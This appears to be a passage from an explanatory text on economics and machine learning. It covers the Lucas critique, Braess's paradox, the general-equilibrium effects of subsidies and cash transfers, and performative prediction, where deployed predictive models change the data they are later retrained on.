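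The subsidy also affects people whose decisions it doesn't change, as Heckman and colleagues showed by simulating a much larger subsidy of $5,000. People who would have gone to college anyway lose about $18,200 in lifetime earnings after tax, because graduate wages fall and they help pay for the programme, but they end up about $420 better off once the subsidy is counted. People who never go to college gain about $9,500 because their skills become scarcer, then lose all of it to higher taxes. About 0.3 per cent of the population would have gone to college without the subsidy but no longer do. A trial with a few hundred students would show none of these effects.

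### Cash transfers in Kenyan villages

Covering more people can also make a policy work better. Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. In the twelve months when it paid out the most, the transfers amounted to more than 15 per cent of annual output in the villages that received them. Spending on that scale could have led shopkeepers to raise their prices, which would have reduced the value of the transfers and hurt neighbours who got nothing.

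Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, tested this in 653 villages. They randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to high or low coverage, with transfers going to two-thirds of the villages in a high-coverage group and one-third in a low-coverage group. Within those villages, every household with a thatched roof received a transfer.

Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when the most money was arriving. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending about 13 per cent more, roughly the same increase as recipients. Much of their extra income came from wages, because local businesses were selling more and paying their workers more. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. In the tuition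 subsidy formula, this would correspond to a k of −0.6, because extra spending led to more spending instead of discouraging it.

An ordinary trial would have slightly understated how much the programme raised recipients' spending. Recipients spent $294 more a year than similar households in villages without transfers, in dollars adjusted for local purchasing power. But some of the money had reached those villages too. When Egger and colleagues accounted for this, their estimate of the effect on recipients rose to $339.

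Their tentative explanation is that many businesses had time to spare. The owner was typically the only worker in a shop or workshop, and the average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying another mill.

These results may not carry over to a national programme. Donors outside the area provided the money, so residents didn't pay higher taxes to finance it. A price rise that spread evenly over the whole study area would also have been hard to detect. Egger and colleagues cite a study in Mexico that did find effects on local prices. Paul Niehaus, one of Egger's co-authors, co-founded GiveDirectly.

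### Braess's shortcut and navigation apps

On a busy road, each additional driver slows down the others. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) therefore treats route choice as a game, in which drivers have to allow for the congestion that they and others cause. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road in such a game can make every journey take longer.

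Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the wide road first, so Start to B always takes 45 minutes and B to End takes T/100 minutes. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

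Now a shortcut opens between A and B that takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. When all 4,000 use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody has a reason to go back, because either of the old routes would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The drivers are in equilibrium, and everyone's trip takes 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened.

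A small change to the example shows what can happen as a navigation app spreads. Suppose the shortcut has always existed but only the app's users know about it, and drivers without the app still split evenly between the two old routes. If a share x of the drivers has the app, each narrow road carries 2,000(1 + x) cars, and a trip takes 40 + 40x minutes with the app and 65 + 20x minutes without it.

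| Share of drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 min | 65 min | 65 min |
| 10% | 44 min | 67 min | 64.7 min |
| 25% | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 100% | 80 min | – | 80 min |

When 25 per cent of drivers have the app, a trial comparing drivers with and without it would find that it saves 20 minutes, although the average trip is as long as it was before anyone had the app. Above that share, the average driver is worse off than before, but the app still appears to help in every comparison because drivers without it fare even worse. As in the French trial, part of the measured benefit is harm to the comparison group.

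Suppose the app's developer proves that the recommended route never takes longer than the original 65 minutes. In a model that fixes traffic at today's level, the route takes 40 minutes, which leaves a margin of 25. On the actual roads, it takes 40 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who have the app, so the guarantee fails once that share exceeds 62.5 per cent. This threshold is specific to the invented network in this example, and a real city would have its own. If the detour had enough spare capacity, the app could help everyone at any share.

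### Traffic on new roads

Braess's example fixes the number of drivers at 4,000, but in real cities a faster road also attracts new trips. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared American cities and found that the distance people drive rises in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. By their estimate, 10 per cent more lanes bring about 10 per cent more traffic, so each lane ends up about as full as before. A planner who assumed that traffic would stay constant would have predicted about 9 per cent fewer cars on each lane.

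Residents drive more, businesses send out more lorries, and people move to the city. Little of the new traffic comes from other types of road, so the new lanes don't clear the old streets either. In the 2009 version of the paper, Duranton and Turner also estimated that a city's demand for driving is very elastic, meaning a small fall in the time or cost of a trip leads to many more trips. People still benefit from the extra trips they make.

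### What makes the gap large or small

Spare capacity explains much of the difference between these cases. Kenyan shopkeepers could serve more customers without leaving less for others, whereas an additional car on a full road slows the others. Spare capacity also changes over time, so a trial of job counselling during a boom may find little displacement and be a poor guide to the programme's effects in a recession.

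When a policy raises what people earn, new workers can enter the job and reduce the gain. If Uber paid its drivers more, others could start driving within weeks, but if a hospital paid its surgeons more, new ones would take years to train. The surgeons' gain would therefore last longer, and might disappear only after a two-year trial had ended.

Coverage has to be measured against everyone who competes for the same jobs, customers or road space, including those not eligible for the policy. A trial that varies coverage between separate markets, as in France and Kenya, can show whether the effect changes as p grows. An engineer who uses the result in a world model can then state the highest share tested as a validity condition, because predictions above that share are extrapolations.

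| Change | Small-scale effect | Effect at scale | Time to adjust | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 tuition subsidy (Heckman and colleagues) | College attendance up 5.3% with wages fixed | Up 0.46% | Immediate if students foresee lower wages, otherwise much longer | Calibrated model of the US economy |
| Job counselling (Crépon and colleagues) | Stable employment up 2.5 points against neighbours | Up 0.4 points against untouched markets, not significant | Displacement visible at 8 months | Randomised trial in 235 job markets |
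| 10% fare rise (Hall and colleagues) | Hourly earnings up about 6% in the first week | Up 0.7%, not significant | About 8 weeks | Comparison of fare changes in 36 cities |
| $1,000 cash transfers (Egger and colleagues) | Recipients' spending up $294 a year against other villages | Up $339, and non-recipients' spending up 13% | Measured after about 18 months | Randomised trial in 653 villages |
| Free shortcut (Braess) | First driver saves 25 minutes | Everyone loses 15 minutes | Not part of the example | Worked example |
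| 10% more interstate lanes (Duranton and Turner) | About 9% fewer cars per lane with traffic fixed | Roughly no change | Probably years, since people have to move | Comparison of US cities |

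## The Lucas critique and behaviour that shifts when the rule changes

In the simulated tuition subsidy, early enrolment depended on the wages students expected graduates to earn. People in many other markets also act on expectations, which they base partly on the policies in force. When an operator replaces a policy, people revise their expectations and then their behaviour, so a model fitted under the old policy can mispredict what they do. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976.

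### From a new rule to new coefficients

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Such a model has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for government actions such as tax rates, ε for random shocks, and θ for coefficients that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist put in two different series of future x and kept θ the same.

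Lucas objected that θ partly records people's decisions, such as how much of a pay rise they spend. A household makes that decision by predicting its future income, taxes and prices, and those depend on the rule the government follows. A new rule therefore changes the household's best decision, which changes the coefficient. If λ describes the rule, the correct model is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

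and data from the old rule λ₀ give only θ(λ₀).

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the problem in control engineering terms. Suppose the next state is A times the current state plus B times the action, and the policy sets the action to K times the state. Past data then show only the combined coefficient A + BK. With A = 0.9, B = 1 and K = −0.4, a disturbance halves each period. If the operator changes K to −0.7, the disturbance shrinks to a fifth of its size each period, but a model that contains only the old combined coefficient still predicts that it will halve.

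An engineer can avoid this error by estimating A and B separately. Lucas's objection still applies, because A and B may depend on K when people in the system anticipate what the controller will do.

The idea is older than Lucas's paper. As Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) recount in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, the economist Ragnar Frisch asked in the 1930s which economic relationships would survive a change in the others. In 1953 Jacob Marschak wrote that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including those it causes itself. Lucas cited Marschak as a forerunner, but Marschak thought very few policies would change the structure, while Lucas argued that any change of policy would.

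### A planner who raises inflation

Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, a relationship in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Many economists believed that a government could accept more of the first to get less of the second. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation lowers unemployment only when it comes as a surprise, because firms then mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products and hire more workers.

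For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2 per cent, and people expect 2. An economist with no data on expectations fits the equation

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

and it fits very well. The 7 is really the 6 plus half of the expected inflation. A planner now raises inflation to 6 per cent and predicts unemployment of 4. If people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, the prediction is right for only one year.

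| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Predicted unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

A verifier using the fitted equation would confirm that unemployment never exceeds 5 per cent under the new policy, but unemployment would exceed that limit in the third year. If the planner then returns inflation to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, unemployment rises to 8 per cent.

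More data from the old regime would not have shown that the 7 contained an expectation, because the true equation and the fitted one gave the same answer every year as long as people expected 2 per cent. It would only have made the estimates of the 7 and the 0.5 more precise. Lucas therefore argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate a new policy. Forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating them often and correcting for recent errors, which let them follow the drift in θ without knowing what caused it.

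Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that under some other rule each year's inflation tends to be 60 per cent of the previous year's, and people forecast accordingly. The fitted equation is then

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.3 × last year's inflation

An economist who adds the two coefficients concludes that permanently raising inflation by one point lowers unemployment by 0.2 points. The true long-run effect is zero, because people would stop expecting the extra inflation to fade. Economists had used simulations of this kind to test whether permanent inflation lowers unemployment, and Lucas showed that the results were irrelevant to that question.

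In Lucas's own model even the slope depends on the policy. A seller who sees the price of his product rise has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation. He treats a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise as a real change in demand, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level. When the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic policy then makes σ² four times as large, the share falls to one fifth, and the same surprise raises output only 40 per cent as much as before.

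### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas also estimated how large the error could be. Hall and Jorgenson had measured how tax changes affected business investment, assuming each change was permanent. But governments often offer an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, only temporarily so that firms buy sooner.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 per cent of its value a year, and a firm pays 14 per cent a year for capital. Ignoring other taxes, using the machine for a year costs the firm the purchase price plus the cost of capital, minus the machine's remaining value, or $114 − $85 = $29. With a permanent 10 per cent tax credit, machines cost $90 both this year and next, so the year's use costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, which is $2.90 less.

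Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, with an average of five years between credits, and firms know this. In a year with the credit, the firm buys at $90 and still owns $85 worth of machine when the price returns to normal, so the year costs it 102.60 − 85 = $17.60. In a year without it, there is a one-in-five chance that a credit next year will reduce the value of used machines, which raises the cost to $30.70. The temporary credit therefore saves the firm $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit.

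Lucas's general formula gives this ratio of 4.5, and a ratio of about 7 for a credit that comes and goes every other year. He expected the first ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms needed time to adjust, but still thought the true effect could be several times the published estimate.

A company that manages electric cars could make the opposite mistake. If it halves its charging price for one night, drivers may do most of a week's charging that night. They can't do this every night, so a model fitted to the one-night offer would overstate their response to a permanent price cut.

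### Structural parameters

Lucas's remedy was to estimate quantities that stay the same when the rule changes, and use them to work out what people would decide under the new rule. These quantities, called structural parameters, usually describe preferences, such as how much people dislike risk, or technology, such as how fast a machine wears out. In the tax example, anyone who knows the wear rate, the cost of capital and the demand for the product can calculate the response to a permanent credit, a temporary one or one that no government has tried.

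The calculation also needs an assumption about what people expect. Lucas used rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the true probabilities given what they know. He thought this reasonable only for rules that people know and understand. If a government acts without any announced pattern, Lucas argued, no model can predict the response, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". An operator that keeps its AI policy secret would face the same difficulty.

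Macroeconomists now build many of their models this way. In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and firms with specified preferences and constraints plan ahead under random shocks, and the modeller solves for their decisions again whenever the policy changes.

It is much less clear which parameters stay fixed. Many DSGE models assume that a constant share of firms can change their prices each month. But if inflation rose from 2 to 20 per cent, restaurants would surely reprint their menus more often. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists keep attacking this assumption, and a similar one about long-term wage contracts, on these grounds. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a blog post, argues that even demand curves depend on wider economic conditions. Another post, *the lucas critique and hard money* (2012), argues that macroeconomists decide by consensus,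 without evidence, which parts of a model count as structural, and that this lets political bias in.

*The Lucas Critique*, an essay on J. W. Mason's website, objects that if the economist knows the policy might change, people in the model should know it too and should have prepared for it. Lucas's tax-credit example partly meets this objection, because firms there know the odds that the credit will start or stop. But the economist then has to know what odds the firms have in mind.

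A structural model therefore still assumes that something stays constant. People's dislike of risk is probably safer to treat as constant than the 7 in the planner's equation, but an engineer who relies on this assumption should state it and, where possible, check it against an earlier policy change.

### How large the shift has been in practice

The economists whose models Lucas attacked mostly accepted his logic but doubted its importance. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues (2017) collect their answers in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*. Franco Modigliani agreed that policy can change the structure of the economy but said he objected to the applications. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly.

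American inflation reached 12 per cent in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9 per cent soon afterwards, a combination that the old Phillips curve did not allow. Younger Keynesians, among them Alan Blinder, Olivier Blanchard and Robert Gordon, tested whether the coefficients had moved. They concluded that the instability Lucas described did not show up in the data, and that supply shocks explained the 1970s more simply. A jump in the price of oil raises prices and reduces employment at the same time, so a modeller can add it without assuming that anyone's behaviour has changed.

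Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested it on the demand for money in Britain by checking whether the coefficients stayed constant while the processes behind the explanatory variables changed. Their test rejected the critique, and they report that numerous other studies rejected it for other relationships.

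These findings are good evidence that people don't overhaul their behaviour whenever a policy changes, but they are weaker evidence about large changes. In the planner's example, raising inflation from 2 to 2.5 per cent eventually moves the 7 to 7.25, which would be hard to detect among the normal changes in unemployment. Raising it to 6 per cent moves the 7 to 9. A model that has looked stable through a history of small changes can therefore still fail under a large one, such as an AI policy that differs greatly from anything tried before.

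Eric Leeper and Tao Zha turned this into a practical rule in 2003. They argued that old coefficients remain usable if a change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains. This rule could serve as a validity condition for a verified policy, although an engineer would still have to find out how much people notice.

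### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

Under some conditions, economists can predict the effects of a new rule without a full structural model. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, start from policy shocks, which are surprise departures from the existing rule. An older method imitates a new rule by adding a fresh surprise in every period, but people who knew about the rule would expect its effects from the start rather than be surprised each period.

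McKay and Wolf instead combine several kinds of shock that all become known at the start. Suppose a central bank wants to know what would happen under a rule that keeps interest rates 1 point higher this year and next after some event. One past shock made rates 1 point higher at once and half a point higher the next year, and spending fell by 0.6 per cent in the first year. Another was an announcement that rates would be 1 point higher the following year, after which spending fell by 0.4 per cent straight away.

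The first shock plus half of the second gives the required path of 1 point in both years, so the predicted fall in spending this year is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 per cent. The older method would use the first shock now and a half-point surprise next year. It would predict a fall of only 0.6 per cent this year, because nobody would expect the second rise.

The method requires responses to be linear, so that twice the shock has twice the effect. It also requires the policy to influence people only through the path they expect for the policy instrument, here the interest rate, whatever the reason for that path. Many standard models meet this second condition, but it fails when people treat the policymaker's actions as clues to something they can't observe, as bidders might if they thought a large AI system had better forecasts than they did.

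In principle, a researcher needs a separate shock for every future period. McKay and Wolf had two, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. They looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. This worked well for several rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not for one that holds the interest rate constant.

They also warn that the method is poorly suited to policies that move the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. The planner who wants to raise the target from 2 to 6 per cent therefore can't rely on it. The method may suit an operator who adjusts how strongly a tariff responds to demand, provided that past records include both sudden and pre-announced price changes.

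### Learned models under a changed rule

Machine learning can find patterns that older statistical methods miss, but it faces the same problem when the data come from one policy. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) gives the example of an airline that uses its sales records to learn how passengers respond to the price of business class. Some frequent flyers buy a cheap seat and hope for a free upgrade. If the airline tightens its upgrade rules for passengers who take many cheap flights, those who usually buy expensive tickets have less competition for upgrades. They become more willing to risk buying a cheap seat, and so more sensitive to the business-class price, but the airline can't tell how much more from records made before the change.

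Fernández-Villaverde allows for two exceptions. Machine learning can evaluate policies from experimental data, and it can help estimate structural models. But a company can't experiment with everything. Amazon can easily vary the recommendations on its home page, while an airline that kept changing its upgrade rules would annoy its customers. A more capable AI system might also go beyond the old sales records by drawing on evidence from other airlines or working out how passengers would reason.

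In late 2025 Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested the idea in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a small standard model of output, inflation and interest rates, under many combinations of parameters. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on the data and tested it on combinations it had not seen.

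The transformer followed the simulated economy closely for 50 periods, though it slightly underestimated the extremes. A simple regression on past values had errors about ten times as large in the forecasting test. When Gupta and Imas asked the transformer to predict the effect of a single shock, it usually got the initial direction and rough size right, but its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes changed sign. They concluded that such models weaken the critique for nearby policies without removing it.

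The test was easier than it looked. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a post on the blog Why Macro, points out that the transformer received the model's parameters and the shocks, which no real economist can observe. The test parameters also came from the same range as the training ones, and performance got worse as another researcher, Apoorva Lal, moved them further outside that range. Gupta and Imas then trained a version that saw only economic outcomes, and it beat a standard statistical filter. The post objects that the filter had only one series of data to learn from.

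The post takes its title from a paper by Chib and Tan (2025), who trained a transformer on both real data and data simulated from a DSGE model. The transformer forecast many real economic variables well, but according to the post it predicted extreme deflation just before the inflation surge of the early 2020s. These results test forecasting, and Lucas never denied that a model could forecast well under an unchanged rule.

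Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a more direct test by training several kinds of model under one policy rule and testing them under another. Under the original rule, the models' errors were at most about 0.08 of each variable's normal variation.

| Simulated change of rule | Model | Error after training on the old rule | Error after training on many rules and larger shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
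| Government spending is higher and more persistent | Linear | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Government spending is higher and more persistent | Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | Linear | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | Transformer | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The spending rule moved the economy into conditions that the training data did not cover, where the more flexible model did much worse than the linear one. The stricter central bank kept the economy within a narrower range than before, so models trained on the old rule were still roughly right. How far a new rule takes people from familiar conditions may therefore matter more than how much the rule itself changes.

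Training on many rules cut the errors sharply, but Xu acknowledges that the rules in the test lay within the range the training data covered. Those data came from a DSGE model that computed people's decisions under each rule, and the same model supplied the correct answers for the test. If a learned world model trained this way were used in a real economy, it would also reproduce any errors in how the DSGE model predicts people's responses.

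## Measuring how far a deployed model changes its own data

When a learned model stops predicting well, people usually retrain it on fresh data. A bank whose estimates of default risk have drifted might refit them to last year's loans, but the bank may have caused some of the drift. It charges applicants more interest if they look risky, the extra interest makes them more likely to default, and those defaults enter the data for the next version. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it forecasts.

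Lucas's argument implies that data from before a rule change can mislead, but it gives no general measure of how much. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for machine learning. Here "model" means a predictive model, which is part of the policy because someone acts on its forecasts, and not the world model an engineer uses to verify a policy.

### The distribution map and its sensitivity

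Let θ be the list of numbers that determines a predictive model's forecasts. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that people produce once that model is in use. It corresponds to W(π), the environment that a policy produces. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a single case z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

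An ordinary test on old data draws z from D(φ) instead, where φ is the model that was running when the bank collected the data.

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by a number ε. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. Using a fixed model means assuming ε = 0.

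The sensitivity ε limits the error from testing a new model θ on data collected under the old model φ. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the new model's average loss once deployed differs from its average loss in the test by at most L·ε·‖θ − φ‖. An engineer who knew ε could therefore work out how far a new model can depart from the old one before the test result stops being useful.

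The basic framework leaves out time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that people in the framework react to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Unlike the public in the inflation example, they don't learn gradually.

### Retraining a forecast that attracts listeners

Suppose a music service publishes a forecast θ of how many thousand people will play a new song. A high forecast attracts listeners, so the number of plays averages 10 + εθ. The service measures its error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The best forecast for any set of data is then the average outcome, and each retraining sets

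θₜ₊₁ = 10 + εθₜ

With ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. A forecast of 20 produces an average of 20, so retraining no longer changes the forecast. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. The equation still has a solution at −50, but a song can't have negative plays, and retraining moves the forecast away from that value.

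Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their retraining theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when the data or θ move by one unit.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so each set of data has one clearly best model.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

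Retraining then converges to a single model θ_PS that reproduces itself, and after k rounds

‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

People must react gradually, and weakly enough that each retraining corrects more error than the new reaction adds. For the squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance to 20 halves each round, falling from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

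If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss has no curvature and the model alternates forever between the two ends of its permitted range, however weakly people react.

The question of whether a published forecast can come true is much older. In their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the outcome and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. The retraining theorem adds conditions under which a company will find such a forecast simply by refitting its model.

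If the conditions hold, the effect of a temporary disturbance should also fade as the company keeps retraining. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, its recommender system learned from the behaviour that the campaign caused, and users' engagement with the platform changed persistently. Perhaps the effect was fading slowly, or the system had more than one resting point and the campaign pushed it from one to another.

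### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model measured on the data it would itself produce. In the music example, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, because the forecast changes the average number of plays but not how widely plays vary around that average.

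Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a video service. Half its viewers are fans of cooking shows. Without prompting, 70 per cent of the fans and 30 per cent of the other viewers would watch a new one. The service predicts that the chance of watching is 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the rest. It promotes the show more to viewers with higher predicted chances, which changes the actual chances to 0.7 + 0.2θ for fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for the rest.

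| Model | θ | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on data from before the launch | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

In general, if the groups start at 0.5 ± μ and the reaction has strength ε, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups. It describes each group less accurately, but its predictions push people towards more predictable behaviour, which lowers the total error. Retraining would undo the exaggeration, so the optimal model isn't stable.

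The gap is small when people react weakly. For a strongly convex loss, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, with L as before.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, an engineer collects data while the model is running, finds the model that fits those data best, and sees whether the running model fits them equally well. To confirm that a model is optimal, the engineer would need to know what data every other model would produce. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

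### Accurate predictions with bad outcomes

Both definitions concern the model's error, which may have little to do with how people fare. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict survival for a group of patients. Sixty per cent survive with intensive treatment and 5 per cent without it, and doctors withhold the treatment if the predicted chance is below 20 per cent. A model trained on data from doctors who rarely gave this treatment predicts 5 per cent. The doctors withhold treatment, 5 per cent survive, and retraining produces the same prediction. A model that predicts 60 per cent is also stable, because the doctors then treat the patients and 60 per cent survive.

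The optimal model predicts 5 per cent survival. An almost certain death is easier to predict than an outcome with a 60 per cent chance of survival, so the model's average squared error is 0.0475 instead of 0.24. An engineer who verified only accuracy on the data the model produces would therefore prefer the model that lets 55 more patients in every hundred die. Writing the specification in terms of survival avoids this mistake, but then the engineer has to know what would happen to patients under treatment, which the records of untreated patients don't show.

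*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) characterises a set of medical models that harm a group of patients yet still separate high-risk from low-risk patients accurately after deployment. The paper also proves that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing. The model that predicts 60 per cent is an example if the hospital was already treating everyone.

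A useful prediction can look wrong because people acted on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, contrasts models that predict death with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A high score from the second kind can bring a patient extra care that prevents the return, so a correct warning appears in the records as a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it may rate similar patients as low risk, and they could lose that care. Fybish and Susnjak propose that practitioners rate how strongly a model influences outcomes and how serious the consequences are, then choose how much algorithmic or human intervention it needs.

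### When people react strongly or suddenly

The retraining theorem assumes that a model's influence on its data is weak and gradual. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Decisions often depend on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance jumps at that point. A tiny change in the model can move a pupil across the cutoff and sharply change their chance of graduating, so no finite ε bounds the reaction.

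There may be no stable model when people change their behaviour at a cutoff in the forecast. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. Otherwise they use it and it jams. Retraining the app each day on only the latest day's data makes its forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent indefinitely.

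Even when the reaction is gradual and a stable model exists, finding it can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty rises abruptly once εβ/γ passes 1. Just above that value, computing even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem that computer scientists think has no efficient solution method. This is true even with a squared error and reactions that follow a straight line. The music example avoids this difficulty because it has only one parameter, so −50 is easy to find.

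Randomising removes both obstacles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies algorithms that update a model after each new piece of data. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than T, average regret per round tends to zero. Several common methods have such slow-growing regret, including suitable versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error.

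Farina and Perdomo prove that if a company keeps all T models and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable to within Regret/T on average. This holds for any distribution map, including one with sudden jumps, because the algorithms that produce the models guarantee low regret even against an opponent who chooses the data after seeing the model. People's reactions to a model therefore can't push regret above that guarantee.

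The app can achieve this by retraining on all past days instead of only the last one. Its forecasts are then 0, 100, 50, 67, 50 and 60 per cent, and they approach 50. The mixture is stable because the bridge jams on half the days, so 50 per cent would have had the lowest squared error of any constant forecast. But the bridge still jams every second day, and each jam would violate a specification that required it to stay clear.

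Mixtures also have practical drawbacks. Two applicants with identical records can get different answers from a bank that picks its model at random, and the bank has to deploy many models to build the mixture. In their other 2026 paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The earlier method would need thousands or more. They also prove that no method can do much better when δ is very small. A large platform may deploy only a few dozen models a year, so even the faster method suits only models with few parameters.

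Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers who know the distribution map well enough to simulate it can retrain the model in the simulation, without exposing real people to each version. The resulting model is stable for the simulated people, but the engineer still has to show that real people react the same way.

### Performative power

A company that barely influences its users has little reason to worry about any of this. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure that influence. For each action f that a firm could take with its algorithm, such as a new ranking, they compare every participant's current data z(u) with the data z_f(u) that the participant would produce under f. The firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

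P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The researcher chooses what the distance measures, for example minutes spent watching a certain type of video. The definition doesn't require knowledge of prices, market boundaries or how the algorithm works.

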